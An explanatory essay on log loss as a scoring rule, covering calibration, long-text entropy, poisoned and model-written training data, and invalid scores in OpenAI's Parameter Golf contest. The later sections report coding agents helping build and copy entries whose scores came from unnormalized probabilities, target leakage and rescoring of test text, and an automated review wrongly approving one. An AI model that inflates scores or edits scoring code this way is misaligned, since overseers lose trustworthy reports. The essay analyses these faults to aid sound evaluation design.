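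If a context never occurs in the data distribution, that ratio is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The context has zero weight in the expected loss, so every answer is equally optimal, whether sensible or dangerous. The model's answer is a by-product of what it learned from other contexts. It may well be good, but log loss gives no reason to expect that.

Neither kind of error is gaming, because neither improves the score.

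### Close in loss and far from the target

In *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (NeurIPS 2019), Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner warn that strict properness is not enough for learning a distribution, because a candidate distribution may be far from the target and still have a loss arbitrarily close to the optimum. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

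Log loss itself gives some protection against this. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. If a candidate's excess loss is 0.02 nats, its total variation distance from the target is at most 0.1, so the probability it assigns to any set of outcomes differs from the target's by at most 10 percentage points.

But total variation also weights each context by its frequency. Over all contexts and next tokens, the distance between the model that was wrong about the drugs and the true distribution is only about 0.0000005.

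The protection also weakens for long texts, because the excess losses add up. Suppose a text consists of 1,000 tokens, each "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.57 every time. Its excess loss is only 0.01 nats per token but almost 10 nats for the whole text, and Pinsker's inequality then allows any distance up to the maximum of 1. A real text will contain about 500 yeses and a generated one about 570, so someone who counted them could tell which was which almost 99% of the time.

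A model that can't fit everything may also have to give up accuracy on common material. Haghtalab and colleagues fitted a simple model, which predicts each letter from the ones just before it, to English words mixed with 12% French and German ones. Log loss penalises very small probabilities heavily, so the model fitted the foreign words at the expense of common English ones. They also trained the model with the logarithm of the log loss, which penalises small probabilities less. This second version had a worse log loss, 12.26 against 11.25, but fitted the common words better. Which version is better depends on whether the foreign words matter for the model's intended use.

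### Loss on a sample and loss on the distribution

Developers can only measure the loss on a sample, and a bad forecast can score well on it, like the forecast that gave rain no chance after ten dry days. With many possible outcomes, even a much larger sample may not reveal the mistake. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of a candidate that assigns zero probability to one of many equally likely outcomes. If there are a million outcomes, a sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of missing that one. They add that even when the gap between the loss on the sample and the expected loss is finite, it can be arbitrarily large.

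They show that a calibrated candidate can't go wrong in this way. A candidate is calibrated if the outcomes to which it assigns a given probability have that true probability on average. With $N$ possible outcomes, it must assign each one at least $1/N$ of its true probability, so its loss on any single outcome exceeds that of the true distribution by at most $\ln N$ nats, or 13.8 nats for a million outcomes.

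If a candidate distribution is fixed in advance and far from the truth, a fairly small sample is enough to give it a worse log loss than the true distribution, with high probability. A trained network isn't fixed in advance, because training fits it to the sample. Suppose a training set of a million tokens contains 100 copies of one 200-token passage because a crawler fetched the same page repeatedly. If a good predictor would lose 3 nats on each token of the passage, a model that memorises it lowers its average training loss by 0.06 nats per token. Memorising the passage doesn't help the model predict fresh text that doesn't contain it.

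Memorising a passage may even make fresh text harder to predict. Suppose the passage opens with a common phrase, and the model gives the memorised next word a probability of 0.99, although that word follows the phrase only 20% of the time in fresh text. The excess loss after that phrase is 3.19 nats. But memorising a standard software licence that really does appear on a large share of web pages is good prediction, because it lowers the loss on new pages too.

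If the score is the loss on the training text, memorising an accidental duplicate counts as gaming, and gradient descent reinforces it. But developers can easily detect this exploit with text they kept out of training. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), developers of language models watch the loss on such text closely and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training after it rises because they care about the number of right answers rather than the log loss, and some of those classifiers are severely overconfident.

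### How well calibrated trained models are

A model with the lowest possible loss is calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a model that falls short of the minimum may be calibrated as well. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answers to certain questions, but they are right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce its loss by 0.023 nats per question. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes such easy improvements. This is plausible for common kinds of question, but less so for rare ones, where the improvement would hardly change the average loss.

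To test the idea, they asked each model the same question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", they counted the model's confidence as 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. When pretrained models answered directly, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer.

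Calibration got worse when pretrained models reasoned step by step about mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right on the easier problems, but many of the 50 attempts ended in a different answer, so the measured confidence was too low. The researchers attribute this to models not knowing, before they start reasoning, which answer they are likely to reach, which prevents them from making the easy adjustment.

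Many models were overconfident after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The pretrained version and one trained further with log loss on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. The third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model to prefer the better of two answers and isn't a proper scoring rule. One would expect this result if log loss is responsible for the calibration, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

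*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 models from five providers on multiple-choice questions answered with one letter, and took the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, worsened calibration in most model families, though Mistral's models were an exception. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single letter for each question, so their probabilities no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Such a model has a calibration error of about 10 percentage points on an exam where it gets 90% right and about 60 points on one where it gets 40% right.

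Models trained to reason before answering differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated their probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning and were calibrated about as well as the pretrained models, or better. Müller and colleagues can't explain the difference because the providers don't disclose how they trained these models. It is also unclear why instruction tuning harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had tested tuned models only in the chat format, so the format itself might be partly to blame.

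The evidence on whole answers is mixed. Müller and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and found that the share of answers that agreed was a well-calibrated measure of confidence, even for tuned models. Nakkiran and colleagues used a similar measure and found many tuned models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues' questions were open-ended, whereas in Müller and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, models judged each option separately as right or wrong, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies used models that anyone can download, so their results may not hold for the most capable commercial models.

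A model's stated confidence is usually a worse guide. *BAS* (2026) reports that on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the calibration error of stated confidence was typically between 60 and 90 percentage points. The error fell to a few points after the researchers used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into how often the answers are correct. They caution that this correction depends on how closely those questions resemble the ones users ask.

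This overconfidence raises the log loss, so it isn't a way of gaming that loss. The overconfidence appears after developers start training the model on a different score.

### Small errors in long texts

When a model writes, its own tokens replace real text in the context, and one odd token can lead to a context that hardly ever occurs in human writing. The loss is little guide to what the model will do there, so the model may produce another odd token, and so on.

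Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measure entropy calibration by comparing a model's average log loss on human text with the entropy of its predictions while it writes its own text. This entropy is the average log loss the model would have if its predictions were correct, so the two are equal for a perfect predictor. The model's text tends to become incoherent if the entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low.

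The experiments used four families of models, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The log loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy per token on the models' own text kept rising.

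Larger models were hardly better at this on ordinary prose. The gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.05, so making a model ten times as large reduced the gap by only 11%. For code, the power was about −0.3, and the same increase in size halved the gap. Newer model families improved faster with size than older ones, possibly because their training data had changed.

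Cao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on rare tokens. In their simplified setting, a model goes off the rails whenever it writes a token that occurred only once in training. If this has a probability of 0.05% at each step, the chance that it will happen within 1,024 tokens is 40%. More training data makes it less likely, but how much less depends on how common rare tokens are. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the probability of writing a token that occurred only once in $m$ training tokens is proportional to

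$$m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

For the code, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, so a thousand times more data would cut the probability to a tenth. For the short stories, $\alpha$ was about 1.1, so the same increase would only cut the probability roughly in half, because a larger collection of prose always contains new rare words and facts. The measured rates of improvement were fairly close to these predictions, but three sets of text provide only weak confirmation.

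Assistants nevertheless write long, coherent answers, because developers reduce the entropy in other ways. One is to lower the temperature, the number that the logits are divided by before softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. Instruction tuning also lowers the entropy, and in the largest models the entropy fell too far. Both methods raised the log loss on human text, because they take probability away from unusual things that people write. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could in principle remove the gap without raising the log loss, by favouring tokens after which the text stays predictable. The procedure isn't practical, because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every possible token.

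The build-up of errors is a failure of prediction, since a perfect predictor wouldn't have it. But developers accept a higher log loss to get better text, which is a reason not to use the loss to measure how well a model writes.

### Data that changes

The theorem assumes a fixed data distribution, but the world and the web keep changing. Suppose that 90% of the texts that continue "The prime minister is" give a certain name, and that after an election only 5% of new texts do. A model that matched the old texts exactly would have an excess loss of about 2.0 nats at that point in the new texts. This is an ordinary error that a test on new text would reveal but a test on old text would not.

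People can also change the distribution on purpose. Suppose ten web pages warn about an obscure product, and its seller publishes 90 pages that praise it. If developers collect all of them, the best prediction in that context gives praise a probability of 90%. A model that gave praise 10% would have a loss 1.76 nats higher there. In a collection of a billion pages, the seller's pages are fewer than one in ten million, so the average loss would barely change whether or not the model learned to praise the product. The seller has exploited the way developers collect text, and a model that learned the praise would still be predicting that text accurately.

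If a model matches a mixture of wanted and unwanted text exactly, the unwanted text can do only limited harm to its predictions of the rest. Let $s$ be the share of documents that come from the unwanted source. The model gives every document from the wanted source at least $1-s$ times the probability that a perfect predictor of that source would give it, so its extra loss on that document is at most $-\ln(1-s)$ nats. Even if half of all documents are unwanted, the extra loss is at most 0.69 nats for a whole document, because the opening usually reveals which kind of text it is. But when the model writes without a prompt, half of the documents it produces will be the unwanted kind.

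### Text written by earlier models

A growing share of web text comes from language models, and developers may train new models on it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to a problem they called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes it as a process in which models trained on their own output lose information about the true distribution and get worse with each generation until they are useless.

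For example, suppose each generation is a table of word frequencies that developers fit to 1,000 words sampled from the previous generation. A word with a true frequency of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being missing from the first sample. If it is missing, its probability becomes zero and it can never return. After ten generations, about 84% of such words have disappeared. Every generation has the lowest possible loss on its own training text, but most have an infinite expected loss on human text.

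Keeping human text in the mixture limits the damage. Let $s$ now be the share of training text written by the previous generation, and suppose that each round of training adds an error of at most $\delta$, measured by total variation distance. Each generation inherits only the share $s$ of the error before it, so the total never exceeds

$$\delta+s\delta+s^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-s}.$$

If half the text comes from humans, the total error is at most twice the error of a single round. If a tenth comes from humans, it is at most ten times that error, and with no human text there is no such limit.

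Later research has focused on these more realistic mixtures. *Position* (2025) argues that developers don't delete human text after each generation, so model-written text accumulates alongside it. The human share is falling, but the paper considers it unclear whether that share will approach zero. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale pretraining on a mixture of human and model-written text did not necessarily make predictions worse, and that the right mixture could help substantially. But model-written text in the style of textbooks did produce patterns like those of model collapse.

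*Context Collapse*, however, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of model-written text can stop a model from improving further. The two findings are compatible, because a model can stop improving without being bad. If the model matched the training mixture exactly, having 0.1% model-written documents in the mixture would raise its loss on a human document by at most 0.001 nats. The increase could be larger for a network that fits the mixture imperfectly.

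Model collapse is also an error rather than a form of gaming, since predictions of human text get worse and their log loss rises. But developers can use model-written text to game the score, because text sampled at a low temperature is easier to predict than human text. Suppose human text has an entropy of 2.5 nats per token and model-written text has 1.5. If developers replaced 40% of a human test set with model-written text, a perfect predictor's average loss would fall from 2.5 nats to 2.1, although its predictions were no better. Developers could also do this by accident if they chose between models by their loss on newly collected text that those models had helped to write. That would reward a model for making the web more predictable, just as choosing the multiplier by its results rewarded the exaggerated forecast of a bank run.

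## When the reported number is not a true log loss

In all the examples so far, the loss came from genuine probabilities that the forecaster fixed before knowing the outcome. Software doesn't guarantee either condition. Suppose a program has a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and returns 0.99 as the probability of any token. The scoring code uses only the value for the token that came next, so it reports a loss of $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats, per token on any text. But the values for all 1,024 tokens add up to about 1,014 instead of 1.

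The proof that log loss is strictly proper requires the reported probabilities to add up to at most 1. If they add up to $Z$ instead, dividing each of them by $Z$ gives a genuine distribution $q$, and the expected loss becomes

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln x_i=\text{entropy}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\ln Z.$$

Inflating the total therefore lowers the loss by $\ln Z$ even if the program predicts the text no better. In the example, $q$ is uniform and has a loss of 6.931 nats. Subtracting $\ln Z$, which is 6.921, leaves the reported 0.010. The mistake is easy to miss because log loss is local, so nobody needs to compute the other 1,023 numbers.

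A program can also break the second condition by looking at the answer first. If it gives the answer 0.99 and divides the other 0.01 among the remaining tokens, its probabilities add up to 1 and its loss is still 0.01 nats. A normalization test can catch both faults if the tester keeps the earlier text fixed, reruns the scoring with each possible token in turn as the answer, and adds up the reported probabilities. The program that looks at the answer reports 0.99 every time, so its total is also about 1,014.

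### The Parameter Golf contest

These faults were common in Parameter Golf, a public contest that OpenAI held in March and April 2026 to find the best small language model. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, over 1,000 people sent in more than 2,000 entries. An entry's code and compressed weights had to fit in 16 megabytes. Training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia processors for AI, and evaluation could take another ten. The contest documentation on Mintlify encouraged "aggressive, creative evaluation strategies".

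Entries competed on bits per byte (BPB), with lower scores better, on held-out pages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The formula is

$$\text{BPB}=\frac{\text{log loss in nats per token}}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}.$$

Entrants could choose how to divide the text into tokens. Longer tokens are fewer but harder to predict, so losses per token would not have been comparable between entrants. In one run the loss was 1.973 nats per token and the average token was about 2.44 bytes long, which gives 1.17 bits per byte (BPB). A byte is eight bits, enough to store one English letter, and a model that gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8.

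A compression program can use a model's probabilities to store a text in about as many bits as the model's total log loss on it. The full validation text was about 151 million bytes long, so a model scoring 1.06 BPB could compress it to about 20 million bytes, not counting the model itself.

OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244. *Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest by the participant leon2k2k2k, gives the best valid score as 1.0565, a 14% improvement. Converted to the baseline's tokens, that is a rise in the typical probability of the correct token from about 13% to about 17%.

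Some entrants claimed far lower losses. OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), a list of entries on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes claims from 27 March of 0.0881, 0.0274, 0.0165 and 0.00000035 bits per byte. At the last rate, the 151 million bytes of text would fit in 53 bits, or less than seven bytes. Even if we count the whole 16-megabyte entry as part of the compressed file, the total is about 0.85 bits per byte, which is lower than the 0.9 or so that Mintlify gives for the best large language models without counting their size. The title of the 0.00000035 entry mentions an n-gram cache and full rescoring, two methods that organisers rejected in other entries.

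### Caches that counted the wrong tokens

An n-gram cache records which tokens have followed each short context in the text scored so far. If a context has occurred ten times and "all" followed it six times, the cache gives "all" a probability of 0.6. Many entries combined such a cache with a neural network's predictions. This is a legitimate way to predict text, because documents often repeat names and phrases.

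To save memory, entrants used hashing, which assigns each context, and each pair of a context and a next token, to one of a fixed number of slots. Different pairs can share a slot, and their counts are added together. Suppose a table with 4 million slots has taken in 60 million tokens, so that the average slot has a count of 15. For a token that has never followed the current context, the slot for the pair and the slot for the context may each hold a count of about 15. The program then reports a probability near 1, as it would for almost any other token.

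Some entrants argued that their formula for combining counts with the network's probabilities always gave a proper distribution. For token $w$, it was

$$\frac{c_w+\beta p_w}{C+\beta},$$

where $c_w$ is the count for the context followed by $w$, $C$ is the count for the context, $p_w$ is the network's probability and $\beta$ is a constant. These fractions add up to 1 if the counts $c_w$ add up to $C$. When unrelated pairs share slots, the counts usually add up to much more.

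Idan3011 (2026), in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*, claimed a score of 0.3922 and stated that the probabilities were normalized over all 1,024 tokens. The code looked up all 1,024 counts but divided by $C+\beta$ instead of by their sum plus $\beta$. AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, corrected the denominator and got 1.5134. The network without the cache scored 1.1474, so the cache had made the predictions worse. The wrong denominator had multiplied the probability of the correct token by a geometric mean of 6.6. Idan3011 agreed that the whole gain came from collisions in the table and closed the entry the same day.

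The organisers also objected that these caches used the target, the token to be predicted. *0.8128 BPB* (shinegami-2002, 2026), an entry written with the coding agent Claude Code, improved the score from 1.1218 to 0.8128 with a cache. A reviewer pointed out that the lookup key included the target and that 99.994% of lookups had found a match. The hit rate may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the cache fell back on contexts as short as one token, and with a small vocabulary almost every token has occurred before.

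Log loss requires the probability of the target, so a program has to use the target to look it up. With exact counts, looking up one pair gives the same number as computing the whole distribution and reading off one entry. The lookup becomes a leak when the numbers for the possible targets don't add up to 1, or when the program uses the target to decide how to predict.

leon2k2k2k describes an example of the second fault. One program raised the probability of a likely word ending, but only if the real next token did continue the word. Suppose the network gives "ing" and a new word 0.5 each, and the adjustment changes this to 0.9 and 0.1. If "ing" comes next, the program applies the adjustment and reports 0.9. If a new word comes next, it doesn't apply the adjustment and reports 0.5. Both distributions are genuine, but the two reported numbers add up to 1.4. Entrants later removed the parts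 of this method that looked at the target, and the rest survived into the best valid entry.

The organisers took some time to decide whether to allow hashed caches. *Record* (dentity007, 2026), an entry that claimed 0.11556, quotes an organiser as "leaning toward legal" on 26 March. In a comment on the same page, a reviewer dates the ruling against the caches to 27 March and lists more than 15 entries closed under it by 11 April. When resubmitted without the cache, these entries scored around 1.10 to 1.15. As a valid alternative, the organiser had suggested looking up the context alone and using the result to adjust the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

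### Learning from the test text

Some entrants scored the text more than once. TimPietrusky, in *Record*, first went through the validation text to build a cache, then rescored every token with the complete cache, which by then included the token itself and everything after it. The claimed score was 0.0939, while the network alone scored about 1.124. The program in minh-stakc (2026), also in *Record*, trained on each document over several rounds and counted only the scores from the last round, which lowered the result from 1.1264 to 0.8186. An organiser called this "equivalent to training on test" and closed the entry.

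A program that uses later text can pass a normalization test at each position even though its probabilities for whole texts don't add up to 1. Suppose a text consists of two coin tosses that always match, with HH and TT equally likely. A program that predicts each toss by reading the other gives the correct result a probability of 1, so its loss is zero. At each toss, with the other held fixed, its probabilities add up to 1. But it gives both HH and TT a probability of 1, so its probabilities for whole texts add up to 2. Its reported loss is $\ln 2$ (about 0.693) nats below the text's true entropy.

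During the contest, participants drew up four conditions for a valid score, which leon2k2k2k lists:

1. The probability of a token depends only on the entry and the tokens before it.
2. The probabilities add up to 1.
3. The program scores a piece of text before learning from it.
4. The program scores each token only once.

These conditions still allow a model to learn during the test. OpenAI singled out an entry that scored each document piece by piece, training a small set of additional weights on each piece after scoring it. The weights were reset before the next document. This is valid because the chain rule allows each token's probability to depend on the earlier tokens in any way, including through training on them. If a rare surname has a probability of 0.001 the first time and 0.5 later in the document, its loss falls from 6.91 nats to 0.69 because the model has learned something about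 the document. The score is a true log loss, but it measures the model together with its method of learning.

### Dividing a token's probability among its bytes

Some entrants claimed scores between 0.90 and 1.014 without a hashed cache. They combined a token-predicting network with PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts the next byte from the last few. This required converting token probabilities into byte probabilities. If a token of $n$ bytes had probability $p$, they gave each of its bytes $p^{1/n}$. The product of these is $p$, so the conversion by itself left the score unchanged.

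But the byte probabilities don't add up to 1. In *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, leon2k2k2k gives an example with two two-byte tokens that begin with "a", each with probability 0.25, and a one-byte token "b" with probability 0.5. The conversion gives "a" a probability of $0.25^{1/2}+0.25^{1/2}=1$ as the first byte and gives "b" 0.5, for a total of 1.5. A valid conversion adds up the probabilities of the tokens that begin with each byte, which gives "a" and "b" 0.5 each.

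The table shows the losses for the token " today" in one real sentence. The entrants' conversion gives every byte the same loss, while the valid conversion puts almost all the loss on the letters that distinguish "today" from other words.

| Byte | Entrants' conversion | With PPM-D added | Valid conversion | With PPM-D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 1.476 | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| t | 1.476 | 1.514 | 1.519 | 1.554 |
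| o | 1.476 | 1.513 | 2.388 | 2.333 |
| d | 1.476 | 1.580 | 4.939 | 5.006 |
| a | 1.476 | 0.103 | 0.000 | 0.061 |
| y | 1.476 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.054 |
| Total (nats) | 8.854 | 4.860 | 8.854 | 9.022 |

PPM-D and the network both predicted the space and the last two letters well. Adding PPM-D appeared to help on these letters only because the entrants' conversion had moved part of the loss from the difficult letters onto the easy ones. Over the test text, adding PPM-D appeared to improve the score from 1.083 to 1.032, but with the valid conversion it worsened the score to 1.121. leon2k2k2k, who had submitted one of these entries, credits another participant with noticing that the probabilities weren't valid.

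### Faults that a normalization test misses

Even with valid probabilities, a program can get a better BPB by overcounting the bytes. Counting 5% too many turns a score of 1.10 into 1.048. The two best valid entries were only about 0.001 apart, so a much smaller error could have decided the contest. Mintlify warns that organisers would examine tokenizer changes closely for this reason. The organisers disallowed an entry that lowercased all the text before scoring, because discarding the capitalisation makes the text easier to predict. They accepted a method that recorded capitals with special tokens, which the model had to predict.

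On 30 April, just before the contest closed, several entries reported scores as low as 1.043, when the best valid score was 1.0576. leon2k2k2k traces these to a widely copied script for preparing data. The validation text was the first 50,000 documents, but the script started the training text after the first 10,000, so models trained on 80% of the validation documents. Most entrants had inherited the script without knowing about the fault. Their models' probabilities added up to 1, so checking normalization would not have revealed it. The scores also looked more believable than 0.0881, because a small model can't memorise much in ten minutes.

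### Adjusting weights and editing code

Gradient descent could not have produced the hashed caches or the faulty conversion, because it changes only the network's weights. Softmax makes the outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights are, and a transformer normally blocks each position from receiving later tokens. If the code that calculates the loss is correct, no setting of the weights can make the program report a probability of 0.99 for every possible token.

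If the code is faulty, however, gradient descent will lower the reported number even when the predictions don't improve. Suppose a developer replaces softmax with a function that converts each logit separately into a number between 0 and 1, and keeps $-\ln p$ as the loss. Each step still raises the logit of the token that occurred, but the loss no longer depends on the other logits. Nothing lowers them, so training can push all the numbers towards 1. Similarly, if a bug gives the network access to the next token, it will learn to copy that token.

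Parameter Golf involved a second kind of optimisation, in which people and coding agents changed the programs, compared the reported scores and built on the best ones. This search included the scoring code, so it could find bugs there as easily as real improvements. If ten of 1,000 entries have a bug that brings their score below 1, and all the others score between 1.05 and 1.25, the ten faulty entries take the first ten places.

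A reported score can stop being a true log loss without anyone intending to cheat. TimPietrusky described collisions in the hash table as "beneficial smoothing", which is a natural conclusion if the score improves whenever they occur. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents, and that when an invalid entry had an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its idea and built on it. OpenAI presents this as a problem for reviewing and scoring entries, and doesn't say whether the agents understood that the idea was invalid.

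Agents also helped to find the faults. OpenAI received hundreds of entries on some days, more than people could inspect, so it built a tool based on Codex, its coding agent, to flag entries for human review. Participants also built review tools, but these made mistakes. One automatic review of AnirudhRahul's corrected program found no n-gram cache and recommended accepting the program, although the cache was the reason for the rerun.

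As AI systems do more of the training of models, more of the search for a lower loss will happen through changes to code. The theorem about log loss does not cover an agent that can edit the scoring program or choose the test data. Developers can restore the theorem's conditions by preventing the agent from doing either. The agent's model would supply a logit for every token, based only on earlier text, and a fixed program would apply softmax and calculate the loss.

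A stricter check is to have the model compress the test text and a second computer restore it without access to the original. A program that needs the next token, or any later text, to calculate the next token's probability would fail, because the second computer doesn't have that text yet. A model that learns from each piece after scoring it would pass, because the second computer can restore a piece and then learn from it in the same way. This check is slow, and both computers have to do the arithmetic identically. It also wouldn't have caught the fault in the data script, because what those models had learned about the test documents was stored in their weights. To catch that, developers need to test on text that neither the model nor the agent could have seen.
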